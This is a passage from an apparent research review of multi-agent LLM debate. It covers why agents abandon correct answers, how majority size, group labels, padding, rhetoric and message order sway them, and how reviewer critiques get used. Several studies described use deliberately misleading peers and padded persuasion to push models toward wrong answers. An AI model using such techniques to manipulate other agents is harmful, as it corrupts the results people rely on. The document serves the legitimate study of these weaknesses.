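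To discourage agents from giving in too easily, Hao and colleagues wrote a prompt telling them to change their answer only if they could find a concrete reason why it was wrong. They used the prompt on the 20% of answers that a statistical model rated most likely to change to a peer's answer. The statistical model used information available during a debate, such as how many peers agreed with the agent.

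In this group, harmful adoption fell by 1.4 percentage points, beneficial adoption by 2.1, and switches from one wrong answer to another by 5.5. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points, with an interval from a loss of 3.5 to a gain of 2.0, so the prompt had no clear benefit.

The same prompt worked well when the researchers used the answer key, which isn't available in a real debate, to select agents that were right and had stayed right when they reconsidered alone. Among the fifth of these agents most at risk, accuracy rose from 42.5 to 57.1 percent. Because these agents started out right, every change was harmful, so any prompt that reduced changes would help.

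Hu's *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) explains why harmful changes are hard to prevent. A change is harmful exactly when the first answer was right, so a filter that blocks only harmful changes has to separate right first answers from wrong ones. Hu measured how well various signals, such as a model's confidence, separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89 on multiple-choice questions and between 0.58 and 0.85 on GSM8K and MATH. A classifier given the models' written reasons for changing their answers scored 0.46 at separating harmful changes from beneficial ones, no better than guessing.

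### The same control on arithmetic

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) used a no-peer control on GSM-Hard, a mathematics benchmark of GSM8K problems with larger, less common numbers. Their other benchmark, MMLU-Hard, mixes college mathematics with physics, formal logic, econometrics and accounting.

Ten copies of a small model answered each problem and then revised their answers twice. In the debate, every agent read the answers and shortened explanations of the other nine. In the self-correction control, each agent saw only its own previous answer. In a second control, agents read explanations their peers had written for unrelated problems. Each condition ended with a vote among the ten agents.

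| Benchmark and model | One attempt (%) | Debate (%) | Unrelated explanations (%) | Self-correction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
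| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Debate scored below self-correction in all six comparisons, although the differences for Llama were not statistically significant. It also used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Qwen's GSM-Hard scores are the most reliable because they come from 1,017 problems, while the others come from 100 each. On those 1,017 problems, debate scored 33 points higher than a single attempt, but agents gained slightly more from self-correction, without reading one another's work.

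Qwen also did better with unrelated explanations than with relevant ones. The unrelated explanations still contained worked arithmetic, so they may have helped as examples. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's placebo test, messages about a different question likewise preserved most of the benefit of debate.

In the last round on GSM-Hard, Qwen agents abandoned 6.9 percent of their correct answers when they could read their peers' work and 6.2 percent in the control, where they couldn't. So peers seem to have caused few of these errors.

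In the last round of debate on GSM-Hard, Ministral's agents abandoned 70 percent of their correct answers, but they didn't converge on a majority answer. Agreement on the most common answer was 42 percent, compared with 55 percent under self-correction. Adding unrelated explanations to the prompt lowered accuracy from 48.3 to 31.3 percent, and adding relevant ones lowered it to 20.7 percent. The extra text alone may therefore account for more than half of the drop seen with relevant explanations.

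Bertalanič and Fortuna blame much of debate's failure on "sycophancy", which they describe as agents abandoning their own reasoning for the most common peer answer. They report rates of up to 85.5 percent in their main experiments, but the measure seems to include agents that held that answer all along. When the explanations came from unrelated four-option questions, the rate was still about 25 percent, which is what chance matches would produce. In a later test with a reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, the rate was 97.4 percent in a round where only 2.2 percent of agents changed their answers.

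Debate did better than self-correction in two smaller tests of 100 problems each. The reasoning model scored 90 percent on MMLU-Hard with debate and 87 percent with self-correction, though on GSM-Hard it scored 72.0 percent with debate and 73.6 percent with self-correction. A mixed team of Llama and Ministral agents scored 62 percent on GSM-Hard with debate and 50 percent with self-correction. A team of Qwen and Llama agents scored 33.7 percent with debate and 35.0 percent with self-correction.

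The prompts may also have put debate at a disadvantage. They limited first answers to four lines of working, which left the other agents little to check. One Qwen agent scored 43.5 percent on GSM-Hard when told to work carefully and verify its answer, up from 25.6 percent. Debate might be more useful among agents that write full solutions.

### Giving in while still representing the original premise

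An agent's stated agreement is also weak evidence that its peers persuaded it. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had agents discuss 50 political and social questions with no correct answer. Agents reported strong agreement in 71 to 96 percent of replies when told to be friendly, and in 10 to 19 percent when told to be hostile. Yet in every set-up, over 90 percent of final choices matched the agent's initial choice.

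Conversely, an agent can state its peers' answer while its internal activity still reflects the reasoning behind its own. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) studied this with two-step factual questions, not math problems. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, a model must first identify Spain, then Madrid. Three scripted peers all say Rome. Nobody mentions Spain, so any sign of Spain in the model's internal activity was not copied from the conversation.

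Ni and Zou read this activity with the Jacobian lens just before the agent gave its second answer. This method translates the activity in a model's middle layers into a ranking of the words the model is disposed to produce. They measured how often the unstated premise, here Spain, appeared among the top 100 tokens, out of a vocabulary of at least 128,000, and subtracted the same figure for an unrelated premise. A score of 0 means the original premise appeared no more often than the unrelated one, and a score near 1 means it appeared almost every time.

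| Model | Gave in, earlier answer visible (%) | Premise score | Gave in, earlier answer hidden (%) | Premise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8 | 0.85 | 89 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39 | 0.22 | 73 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25 | 0.24 | 36 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90 | 0.03 | 71 | 0.25 |

The scores are for agents that gave in. In all four models, these agents still represented the original premise when their earlier answers were hidden, so they could work it out from the question alone. Hiding the earlier answer also raised the share of questions on which Qwen3.5-4B gave in from 8 to 89 percent. Whether a protocol shows agents their own previous answers can therefore greatly affect how often they give in.

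Ni and Zou then strengthened the original premise inside agents that had given in. At the most effective setting, this made the original answer the most likely one in 41 percent of cases for Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8 percent when they strengthened an unrelated premise. For Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 19 and 9 percent. Strengthening the original premise had practically no effect in Gemma or Llama. They picked the setting after seeing the results, which probably makes the effect look larger than it is.

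A model can represent a premise without believing the answer that follows from it. For example, it may represent Spain simply because the question mentions the Sagrada Familia. The mention can't fully explain the scores, though, because they fell to 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and almost zero for the other models when a coordinator told agents which answer to give. Since an instruction can also lower the score, a low score doesn't show that peers persuaded the agent.

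The scores also depend on the cut-off. With the top 10 tokens instead of the top 100, only Qwen3.5-4B scored above zero when the earlier answer was visible. The method didn't improve voting. In all four models, when the agents debated freely, a vote based on their internal activity in the first round after the initial answers was less accurate than a vote on their stated answers.

These agents also had to complete a sentence in a few words, without writing any reasoning. In a maths debate, a similar conflict could appear in the written steps, for example if an agent's revised solution to the coat problem still includes the raised price of 115.20 but gives 96 as the final answer.

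## What makes an agent adopt another agent's answer?

The number of agents that share an answer usually matters most. Agents also respond to how their peers are labeled, the length and style of a message, and its place in the prompt, even though these don't affect whether the answer is correct. Most of the evidence comes from logic puzzles and multiple-choice questions, and researchers often script the peers so that they can change one thing at a time.

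### How many agents share an answer

In the logic puzzles of *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, agents that shared a correct view with the majority were still right after the exchange over 97 percent of the time. Agents that shared a wrong view with the majority usually kept it. Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected it in 34.4 percent of cases, GPT-5 mini in 30.0 percent, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in only 3.6 percent. These corrections improved a team's final accuracy more than any other kind of change.

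The gap between 97 percent and these figures overstates the influence of the majority, because the majority tends to be wrong about the harder parts of a puzzle, where an agent alone would also struggle to correct itself. The study had no control in which agents reconsidered their answers without peers.

Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) controlled the size of the majority in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*. One agent read the answers and one-sentence explanations of five peers, then chose the final answer. Some peers had hidden instructions to argue for one particular wrong option. The test included 600 questions from science, engineering and mathematics, each with ten options.

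GPT-4o scored 53.8 percent on these questions when all five peers tried to answer correctly. Its score fell to 47.8 percent with two misleading peers, 41.2 percent with three and 19.5 percent with five. Qwen2.5-14B's score fell only slightly with two misleading peers, from 42.5 to 40.8 percent, but dropped to 26.5 percent with three. With five, it scored 8.3 percent, slightly less than random guessing would score.

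Each misleading peer replaced one that was trying to solve the problem, so the drop reflects both an extra wrong answer and the loss of a possible right one. The deciding agent was prompted to choose "based on the responses generated by other agents" and not to explain its choice, which may have made it rely on its peers more than it would in a debate. Kraidia and colleagues (2026) also found that deliberately misleading agents can sway a group.

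In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) measured more directly how often models give up correct answers. They tested 12 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about science, logical deduction and the lengths of lines. They counted only questions that a model had answered correctly alone. The model then saw the question again with answers from seven scripted peers, each giving only a letter, without explanation.

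When all seven peers gave the same wrong letter, the models adopted it 13.3 percent of the time. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people went along with a unanimous wrong group in about 32 percent of trials. One correct ally cut this rate to about 5.5 percent. For the models, one correct peer made no significant difference on average, and five of the 12 models became more likely to adopt the wrong answer.

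The next table shows how often models adopted the wrong answer as more of the seven peers gave the right one. The last column shows results for the small models when the prompt asked them to reason before answering.

| Correct peers out of seven | Large models, 27B and over (%) | Medium models, 7B–14B (%) | Small models, 3B–4B (%) | Small models, reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 | 10.4 | 27.8 | 14.3 |
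| 1 | 6.0 | 13.5 | 29.2 | 14.7 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 11.5 | 25.2 | 13.7 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 6.0 | 15.2 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 9.9 |

Large models became less likely to adopt the wrong answer with each additional correct peer. Small and medium models changed little until the correct and wrong sides were nearly equal in number. Soffer and colleagues describe this as a majority-count rule, under which a model drops the wrong answer once it is outnumbered. That is roughly right, though the drop begins with three correct peers, when the wrong answer still leads four to three. The small group contains only two of the 12 models, and one of them was by far the most easily swayed of all 12.

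Reasoning made the small models follow their peers less, so they also benefited less when most peers were right. It halved the rate at which they followed a unanimous wrong group, but with four correct peers it raised their rate of wrong answers from 3.5 to 9.9 percent.

Each model also tended to adopt wrong answers most often on the tasks it found hardest. An agent has more reason to treat its peers' answers as evidence when it is unsure of its own. Larger models were generally harder to sway, apparently because they could solve more of the questions reliably.

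### Labels on the other agents

Soffer and colleagues also told each model that it belonged to a group, and labelled every peer as a member of the same group or another one. One version used the arbitrary names Group Blue and Group Green, another separated AI systems from humans, and a third separated the model's own family from GPT models. The table gives the average over the three versions. As before, the percentages show how often a model adopted a wrong answer to a question it could solve alone.

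| Source of the wrong answer | Answer only (%) | With reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven unlabelled peers | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| Seven peers from the model's own group | 16.7 | 8.1 |
| Six from its own group, with one correct outsider | 21.4 | 8.0 |
| Seven peers from the other group | 7.6 | 5.6 |
| Six from the other group, with one correct peer from its own | 5.2 | 3.9 |

Models followed their own group more and the other group less. Labelling peers as the other group had the strongest effect when the groups had colour names, which carry no information. A model in Group Blue adopted Group Green's wrong answer only 4.2 percent of the time. Human majorities were an exception, and models followed them about as often as they followed unlabelled peers.

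When the model's own group was wrong, a correct outsider raised the model's adoption of the wrong answer from 16.7 to 21.4 percent, even though the model had reached the correct answer alone. A correct peer from the same group as the wrong majority made almost no difference.

Claims about the peers' safety had a larger effect than the group names, even though such claims don't indicate whether a peer can answer a science question. In one test, the prompt described the peers as safety-aligned or safety-audited but did not mention the model's own status, which raised adoption of their wrong answer to 19.6 percent. When the prompt described the peers as lacking these qualifications, the rate fell to 6.2 percent.

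Most of the differences between groups became too small to detect when the models reasoned first. These peers gave only a letter, so a model had little information besides the number of peers and their labels. In most maths debates, the agents are copies of one model and can read one another's solutions. Labels are more likely to matter in mixed teams if the prompt names the model behind each solution.

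### Stronger models, longer messages and rhetoric

Ko and colleagues tested what they call perceived expertise by having stronger or weaker models write the misleading messages. They did not tell the deciding agent that any peer was an expert. On the science, engineering and mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 25.5 percent when three copies of itself wrote the messages and 18.3 percent when three copies of the larger Qwen2.5-14B did. Qwen2.5-14B's score rose from 26.5 percent against three copies of itself to 31.3 percent against three copies of the smaller model.

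Greater ability doesn't always make a model more persuasive. Across all the subjects in MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B scored 22.6 percent against three misleading copies of Qwen2.5-14B, but 25.2 percent against the more capable GPT-4o. Ko and colleagues suggest that an agent finds messages from its own model family more convincing. Yet Gemma 3 12B, from another family, was as effective as Qwen2.5-14B. The experiment shows that some models write more convincing wrong explanations, but not that the agent reading them infers expertise from them.

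A single misleading peer had more influence when it wrote at length. Ko and colleagues lengthened the peer's explanation from one sentence to three paragraphs on BBQ, a set of questions that test for social stereotypes. Qwen2.5-7B lost 3 to 4 points. Qwen2.5-14B lost about 10 points on questions whose text contained the answer, but almost nothing on questions whose text was ambiguous and whose correct answer was to say so.

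In tests of rhetoric, three misleading peers claimed to be trustworthy experts, presented their case as formal logic, or appealed to emotion. None of these styles made the peers better at misleading Qwen2.5-7B, and on some questions the styles made them worse at it. Claims of expertise and logical-sounding arguments lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy in every subject group of MMLU-Pro. On BBQ, all three styles lowered accuracy by up to 7 points when the text was ambiguous, but none lowered it when the text contained the answer.

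The same model could therefore be swayed by long messages on the clear questions and by rhetoric on the ambiguous ones, and having the evidence didn't reliably prevent this. A third cue, stated confidence, seems to matter less. In the logic puzzles, letting agents see one another's confidence scores did not significantly affect final accuracy.

### Visible reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before their answer, and a protocol can pass this text to other agents or leave it out. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, tested both options by having pairs of models try to persuade each other. The persuader argued for a wrong option on MMLU questions that the listener had first answered correctly. Listeners switched answers more often when they also saw the persuader's chain of thought, by 21 percentage points on average.

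To find out why, Zhao and colleagues replaced the chain of thought with padding, random tokens or a repeated conclusion, each as long as the original reasoning.

| Text added to the persuader's message | Listeners that adopted the wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3 |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8 |
| Meaningless padding | 62.3 |
| Random tokens | 61.6 |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9 |
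| Another model's reasoning about the same question | 32.4 |

Much of the extra persuasion came from length and repetition. Padding produced 16 points of the 19.5-point increase, and repeating the conclusion worked better than the reasoning did. The padding result agrees with Ko's finding on longer messages, though generic filler had the opposite effect on one of the models that Hao and colleagues tested.

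The content of the message still had some effect on the listeners. Including another model's reasoning about the same question made the message less persuasive than including no reasoning at all, probably because that reasoning conflicted with the message's conclusion. The persuader always defended a wrong answer, so the experiment compared padding with bad reasoning and doesn't show that padding is as persuasive as a correct derivation.

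Listeners are also harder to mislead when they reason. With thinking mode on, models that have a switchable thinking mode adopted wrong answers 3.4 points less often when the persuader's message left out its reasoning, and 10.4 points less often when the message included that reasoning. Asking ordinary models to think step by step had a similar but smaller effect.

Extra reasoning offers some protection against misleading peers, but it did not stop o4-mini, a reasoning model, from following a large enough majority. Ko and colleagues gave o4-mini the final decision on the ambiguous BBQ questions about race and ethnicity. It scored 98.6 percent with two misleading peers, 66.8 percent with three and 27.8 percent with five.

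An argument can also become less persuasive when another agent passes it on. In one chain that Zhao and colleagues tested, Qwen3-32B persuaded a Hunyuan model in 54.2 percent of cases when it argued directly, but in 19.6 percent when Llama 3 8B restated its argument. On questions of opinion, some restated arguments were slightly more persuasive than the originals.

In the main experiment, the correct answer was always option A and the persuader always argued for option D. Swapping the two positions changed the exact percentages, but the differences between models stayed much the same.

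### The order of the messages

Even when all agents write at the same time, the program has to put their solutions in some order in each agent's prompt. *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this order matters. Ten agents answered a question separately, then revised once after reading one another's solutions. The program placed the correct solutions first, last, or in an order unrelated to correctness.

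Placing them last gave the best results. It raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B by 22.8 points both on logical deduction and on recognising shapes from written descriptions. A small DeepSeek reasoning model gained 24.4 points on the shapes task. GPT-4o-mini gained only 3 to 4 points, so the effect may be weaker in more capable models.

This order would not work in practice because the program needs the answer key to know which solutions to place last. The gain measures how strongly position can influence agents, not how much accuracy a real protocol could add. A fixed order and a random one gave about the same accuracy, as expected if the correct solution is equally likely to appear in any position.

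Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that doesn't need the answer key. It puts a solution with the most common answer last, and it raised accuracy on logical deduction by 8.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B, 3.6 for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.0 for GPT-4o-mini. This works when the most common answer is usually right. In the coat problem, it would put a solution ending in 96 last and make A's correct solution even less likely to be adopted.

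Placing an answer's solutions later can partly make up for having fewer of them. In a more extreme test with Qwen2.5-7B, the team placed 40 solutions with one answer first, then added solutions with the opposing answer. Under the most favourable conditions, about half as many later solutions were enough to reverse the outcome. The team chose three questions for this test, so the exact ratio may not hold elsewhere.

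*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* reports that debate order had no significant effect. Its agents chose which player in the puzzle to discuss first, but the experiment did not vary which agent's argument came last, so its finding doesn't contradict the result.

### Sound arguments and social cues

Following the majority is often sensible. Suppose an agent starts with even odds between two answers, and each of its four peers is independently right with probability 0.6. If three peers support one answer and one supports the other, the odds that the majority is right are (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25 to 1, or about 69 percent. But if the three are copies repeating the same mistake, they count as a single source, and the odds are even again. An agent with a valid refutation of an answer should reject it, however many peers support it.

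Some evidence suggests that agents respond to good arguments. In the logic puzzles, another model, DeepSeek-R1, rated how sound the agents' reasons were. Agents that followed well-reasoned opinions, their own or a peer's, reached the right answer over 90 percent of the time. Those that didn't were right less than 55 percent of the time, with one exception among the models. However, DeepSeek-R1 was given the correct solution and told to give low marks to any argument against correct reasoning. Its ratings therefore partly measured whether an agent was right, so they were bound to predict success to some extent.

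*When Debate Helps* provides cleaner evidence that correct arguments are more persuasive, because its arguments were equal in length. But the agents tested by Hao and colleagues also followed a majority that gave no argument, and this tendency would also favor a majority that was wrong.

An agent also has to be able to follow a sound argument to be persuaded by it. In the eight-player puzzles, agents that received high-quality reasons from GPT-5 mini ended up right about 80 percent of the time, while those that received them from the weaker GPT-4.1 mini ended up right 93 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that weak agents can't judge how good an argument is. But the two models had different teammates, and GPT-4.1 mini's included the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the difference may have little to do with who gave the reasons.

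On balance, the validity of an argument affects whether agents accept it, but a large majority can override this effect. None of these experiments set one agent with a correct derivation against varying numbers of agents with wrong answers on the same maths problem, so the relative strength of the two influences in mathematics is unknown.

### Evidence from mathematics

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on maths problems. It tests ten teams of three agents, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Working alone, GPT-4o-mini solved 93.2 percent of GSM8K problems, Llama 76.4 percent and Mistral 34.2 percent. The agents in each team answered 100 problems separately, then revised their answers twice during the debate. Each team repeated this with five random samples. The table compares a vote on the first answers with a vote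 after the debate.

| Team | Vote before debate (%) | Vote after debate (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT-4o-mini | 94.0 | 94.4 | +0.4 |
| 2 GPT-4o-mini, 1 Llama | 93.6 | 94.6 | +1.0 |
| 2 GPT-4o-mini, 1 Mistral | 93.4 | 93.0 | −0.4 |
| 1 GPT-4o-mini, 2 Llama | 88.4 | 92.8 | +4.4 |
| 1 GPT-4o-mini, 2 Mistral | 90.2 | 87.8 | −2.4 |
| One of each | 86.8 | 90.2 | +3.4 |
| 3 Llama | 87.6 | 84.2 | −3.4 |
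| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 82.6 | 75.8 | −6.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 61.0 | 64.8 | +3.8 |
| 3 Mistral | 43.6 | 46.4 | +2.8 |

Six teams improved and four got worse, for an average gain of 0.3 points. The largest loss was in a team of two Llama agents and one much weaker Mistral agent, even though the stronger models were in the majority. The standard errors are mostly between 1 and 2 points per score, so the smaller changes are uninformative.

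The same teams did worse on other subjects. All ten lost accuracy on CommonsenseQA and seven lost accuracy on MMLU, with an average drop of 3.4 points on each. This fits the idea that agents can recognise a correct solution more easily in mathematics, but the benchmarks also differ in other ways. For example, GSM8K requires a number, while the other two are multiple choice.

Across the three benchmarks, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to give up a correct answer when no other agent shared it, and less likely to do so as more agents agreed with the answer. On GSM8K, Llama gave up correct answers far more often than GPT-4o-mini or Mistral did. Telling agents to maximise a payoff for correct answers didn't make them give up correct answers less often.

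Like the logic puzzle experiment, the GSM8K experiment had no control in which agents reconsidered their answers without peers. Agents are more often alone in holding a correct answer on hard problems, where they might also change their minds without peers. It is therefore likely, but not proven, that the number of peers who share an answer affects whether an agent adopts it on GSM8K. Ko and colleagues' experiment controlled this number, but only a sixth of its science and engineering questions were mathematics.

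The evidence from mathematics is thinner for the other causes. Du and colleagues found that debate on GSM8K worked better when agents could read one another's reasoning, which suggests that visible reasoning can help when the steps are easy to check. Zhang and colleagues tested message order on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, among other tasks, but the gains of more than 20 points came on tasks about logic and shapes. The experiments on group labels, rhetoric and padding either mixed mathematics with other subjects or left it out. Padding may be less persuasive when the agent reading it can redo the calculation, but nobody has tested this with full written solutions.

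## Why do correct critiques often go unused?

Agents sometimes give up correct answers too easily, but they can also keep wrong answers after receiving a correct critique from another agent. A correct critique can improve the result only if it has uptake, meaning that it changes the next solution the protocol carries forward.

Yang and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory measured uptake on the 4,181 olympiad-level problems that Ballon and colleagues had cleaned. In the main experiment, they used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, for every role at temperature 0, so the protocols differed in their rules and amount of computation but not in the underlying model.

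### Four ways to work on the same problem

In the simplest protocol, one agent writes one solution and submits it. In another protocol, a single agent can submit up to three times. After each failure, the agent sees its rejected answer, a short record of its earlier attempts, and a hint from the grader that doesn't reveal the reference answer.

The planner, executor and reviewer pipeline also allows up to three submissions, with two internal rounds before each. In each round, the executor turns the planner's outline into a candidate solution. The reviewer then either approves the candidate for submission or sends the work back to the planner or the executor with a diagnosis and a suggested fix. The critique appears in a separate advice field in the next agent's prompt, so the executor can ignore it.

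In the peer discussion, all three peers can propose an answer during the confidence poll that picks each speaker. A peer can propose a revision instead of approving the group's candidate answer. If the revision replaces the candidate, the peers review it. They have at most four discussion rounds and two approval rounds to approve an answer unanimously, and the system can submit up to three times.

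| Protocol | Right on first submission (%) | Right within three submissions (%) | Tokens per problem | Grader calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 56.8 | 56.8 | 18,385 | 1.00 |
| Lone agent with retries | 57.4 | 78.8 | 48,123 | 1.69 |
| Pipeline | 72.8 | 85.2 | 400,351 | 2.19 |
| Peer discussion | 78.6 | 89.2 | 616,499 | 1.35 |

Discussion led the pipeline by 5.8 points on first submissions, with a 95 percent interval of 4.7 to 7.0. Retries narrowed the lead to 4.0 points. The next table shows final accuracy by difficulty, leaving out tiers 3 and 10, which have only 20 and 15 problems.

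| Tier | Problems | One attempt (%) | Lone agent with retries (%) | Pipeline (%) | Peer discussion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116 | 93 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 2 | 517 | 87 | 93 | 95 | 95 |
| 4 | 1,106 | 70 | 86 | 88 | 93 |
| 5 | 1,078 | 56 | 78 | 83 | 89 |
| 6 | 497 | 38 | 69 | 79 | 83 |
| 7 | 358 | 29 | 61 | 77 | 81 |
| 8 | 328 | 30 | 69 | 84 | 87 |
| 9 | 146 | 21 | 66 | 82 | 84 |

Discussion outscored the pipeline by 6.5 points on tier 5, its largest lead, but by only 1.4 points on tier 9. On tiers 7 to 10, gpt-oss-120b's grades differed from those of each of two other graders on more than 9 percent of the two protocols' answers, so the small gaps there are hard to interpret.

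### From detection to repair

A critique helps only if the reviewer notices a real error, the next candidate changes, and the new candidate is right. Yang and colleagues measured each step. The peers act as reviewers during the approval phase of the discussion.

| | Pipeline (%) | Peer discussion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that concerned a wrong answer (precision) | 86.1 | 64.4 |
| Wrong answers that received a warning (recall) | 75.4 | 87.2 |
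| Correct warnings followed by a changed answer (uptake) | 33.6 | 93.5 |
| Changed answers that were right | 15.1 | 30.6 |
| Correct warnings that led to a right answer (repair) | 5.1 | 28.6 |

The pipeline's reviewer was more precise partly because more of the answers it reviewed were wrong. The published figures imply that about 64 percent of the answers under review were wrong in the pipeline and 52 percent in the discussion. If the pipeline's reviewer had reviewed the discussion's mix of right and wrong answers, its precision would have been about 78 percent, still well above the discussion's precision of 64 percent.

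The repair rate is the product of the two rows above it. For the pipeline, 0.336 × 0.151 = 0.051, and for the discussion, 0.935 × 0.306 = 0.286. After a correct warning, the pipeline changed its answer about a third as often as the discussion did, and its changes were right half as often. If the pipeline had matched the discussion's uptake but its corrections had been no more accurate, its repair rate would have risen to only 14 percent. Low uptake explains a little more than half of the difference in repair, measured as a ratio.

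A warning counts as correct here whenever the candidate is wrong, even if the reviewer misdiagnoses the error or suggests a wrong fix. The uptake figure also includes answers that would have changed on a second try without any critique, because it lacks the control that Hao and colleagues used.

### A correction that replaced the answer

One tier-6 problem starts with the whole numbers from 1 to 1024. A player pairs them up, replaces each pair with the difference between its two numbers, and repeats this until one number is left. The task is to find every possible final number.

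The difference between two numbers is even exactly when their sum is even, so replacing pairs with their differences never changes whether the total is even or odd. The starting total is 1024 × 1025/2 = 524,800, so the final number must be even. It also can't exceed 1023, the largest difference available in the first round. That leaves the even numbers from 0 to 1022, all of which are possible. Starting with the numbers 1 to 4, the only possible results are likewise the even numbers 0 and 2.

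In the opening poll, a peer labelled Mira proposed the even numbers up to 524,800, which fit the rule about even numbers but exceeded the size limit. Another peer, Talia, proposed the correct range. Mira then spoke for the group, and the even numbers up to 1024 went to review as the candidate. Talia proposed 1022 as the endpoint, the program replaced the candidate with Talia's version, the peers approved it, and the grader accepted it.

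The critique took effect because the protocol made the correction the group's current answer. But Talia had the right answer before any discussion, so the exchange only recovered a minority answer.

The pipeline had the opposite outcome on a tier-5 problem, which asks for the largest starting value that keeps the sequence aₙ₊₁ = aₙ² − 2^(1 − 2020·2ⁿ) bounded. The executor answered 1. The reviewer correctly objected that slightly larger starting values also work, and proposed √(1 + 2⁻²⁰¹⁹). The system submitted 1 anyway, and the grader rejected it.

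The reviewer's answer was also wrong, so adopting it would not have fixed the solution. The correct value, 1 + 2⁻²⁰²⁰, is slightly larger than the reviewer's, because its square is 1 + 2⁻²⁰¹⁹ + 2⁻⁴⁰⁴⁰. Yang and colleagues nevertheless present this as a correct critique that the pipeline failed to use.

### Changing how the critique reaches the executor

Yang and colleagues tried two changes to the pipeline on all 4,181 problems. In one, the executor had to begin its response by acknowledging what the reviewer had noted. In the other, the program placed the critique next to the current candidate in the executor's working context instead of in a separate advice field. The paper gives two slightly different uptake figures for each modified pipeline, so the table shows both.

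| | Standard pipeline | Forced acknowledgement | Critique in context | Peer discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on first submission (%) | 72.8 | 71.0 | 74.5 | 78.6 |
| Right within three submissions (%) | 85.2 | 82.5 | 86.3 | 89.2 |
| Uptake (%) | 33.6 | 17.5 or 20.0 | 22.7 or 24.7 | 93.5 |
| Wrong candidates left unchanged (%) | 48.8 | 79.2 | 69.8 | 26.2 |
| Repair (%) | 5.1 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 28.6 |

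Forced acknowledgement made everything worse. An executor can satisfy the instruction by writing the required sentence and then return the same answer.

Putting the critique in context improved accuracy by about a point, but uptake and repair were both lower than in the standard pipeline. Yang and colleagues see this as partial support for more direct critique, mainly in comparison with forced acknowledgement, which had done harm. They suggest that the new design solved some problems before it needed a useful critique, so uptake was measured on harder ones. They may be right, but then uptake would be a poor guide to which pipeline solves more problems.

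### Critiques that arrive too late

The executor may not always get a chance to use a critique. In the tier-5 example, the second review came at the end of the second internal round, and the system submitted the earlier answer without another revision. If many of the pipeline's unused critiques came in this final review, the two-round limit partly explains its low uptake.

Raising the limit on rounds of internal revision increased first-submission accuracy from 72.8 to 74.8 percent, about a third of the way to the discussion's 78.6 percent. This version used 557,000 tokens per problem, nearly as many as the discussion. So neither the limit on rounds nor the difference in tokens seems to explain most of the discussion's lead.

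Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, ran a smaller experiment in which the solver had to revise its solution after every rejection. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite first attempted 100 Omni-MATH problems once each and got 52 right. Another copy of Gemini, the mid-sized gpt-oss-20b, and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B then each reviewed those same solutions.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Of these, changed | Of these, repaired | Right answers rejected (of 52) | Final accuracy (%) |
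|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model as the solver | 41 | 32 | 9 | 18 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 24 | 12 | 1 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52 |

After a correct rejection, the solver changed its answer 78 percent of the time when its own model was the reviewer and 89 percent of the time when gpt-oss-20b was. So a separate reviewer can get a solver to change its answer most of the time. The models and problems differ from those at Argonne, and the solver ran at a temperature of 0.7, so some answers may have changed by chance. Still, most of the losses in this experiment occurred when the solver replaced one wrong answer with another.

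The reviewer that caught the most errors did not produce the largest gain. The solver's own model, acting as reviewer, rejected 85 percent of wrong answers, but the resulting 6-point gain was not statistically significant. Reviews by gpt-oss-20b produced a statistically significant 12-point gain, although 100 problems are too few to establish that it was the better reviewer overall. Solving a problem with gpt-oss-20b as reviewer used about as many tokens as five single attempts, and Tanveer didn't compare the result with a majority vote among five attempts.

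### Why a changed answer is often still wrong

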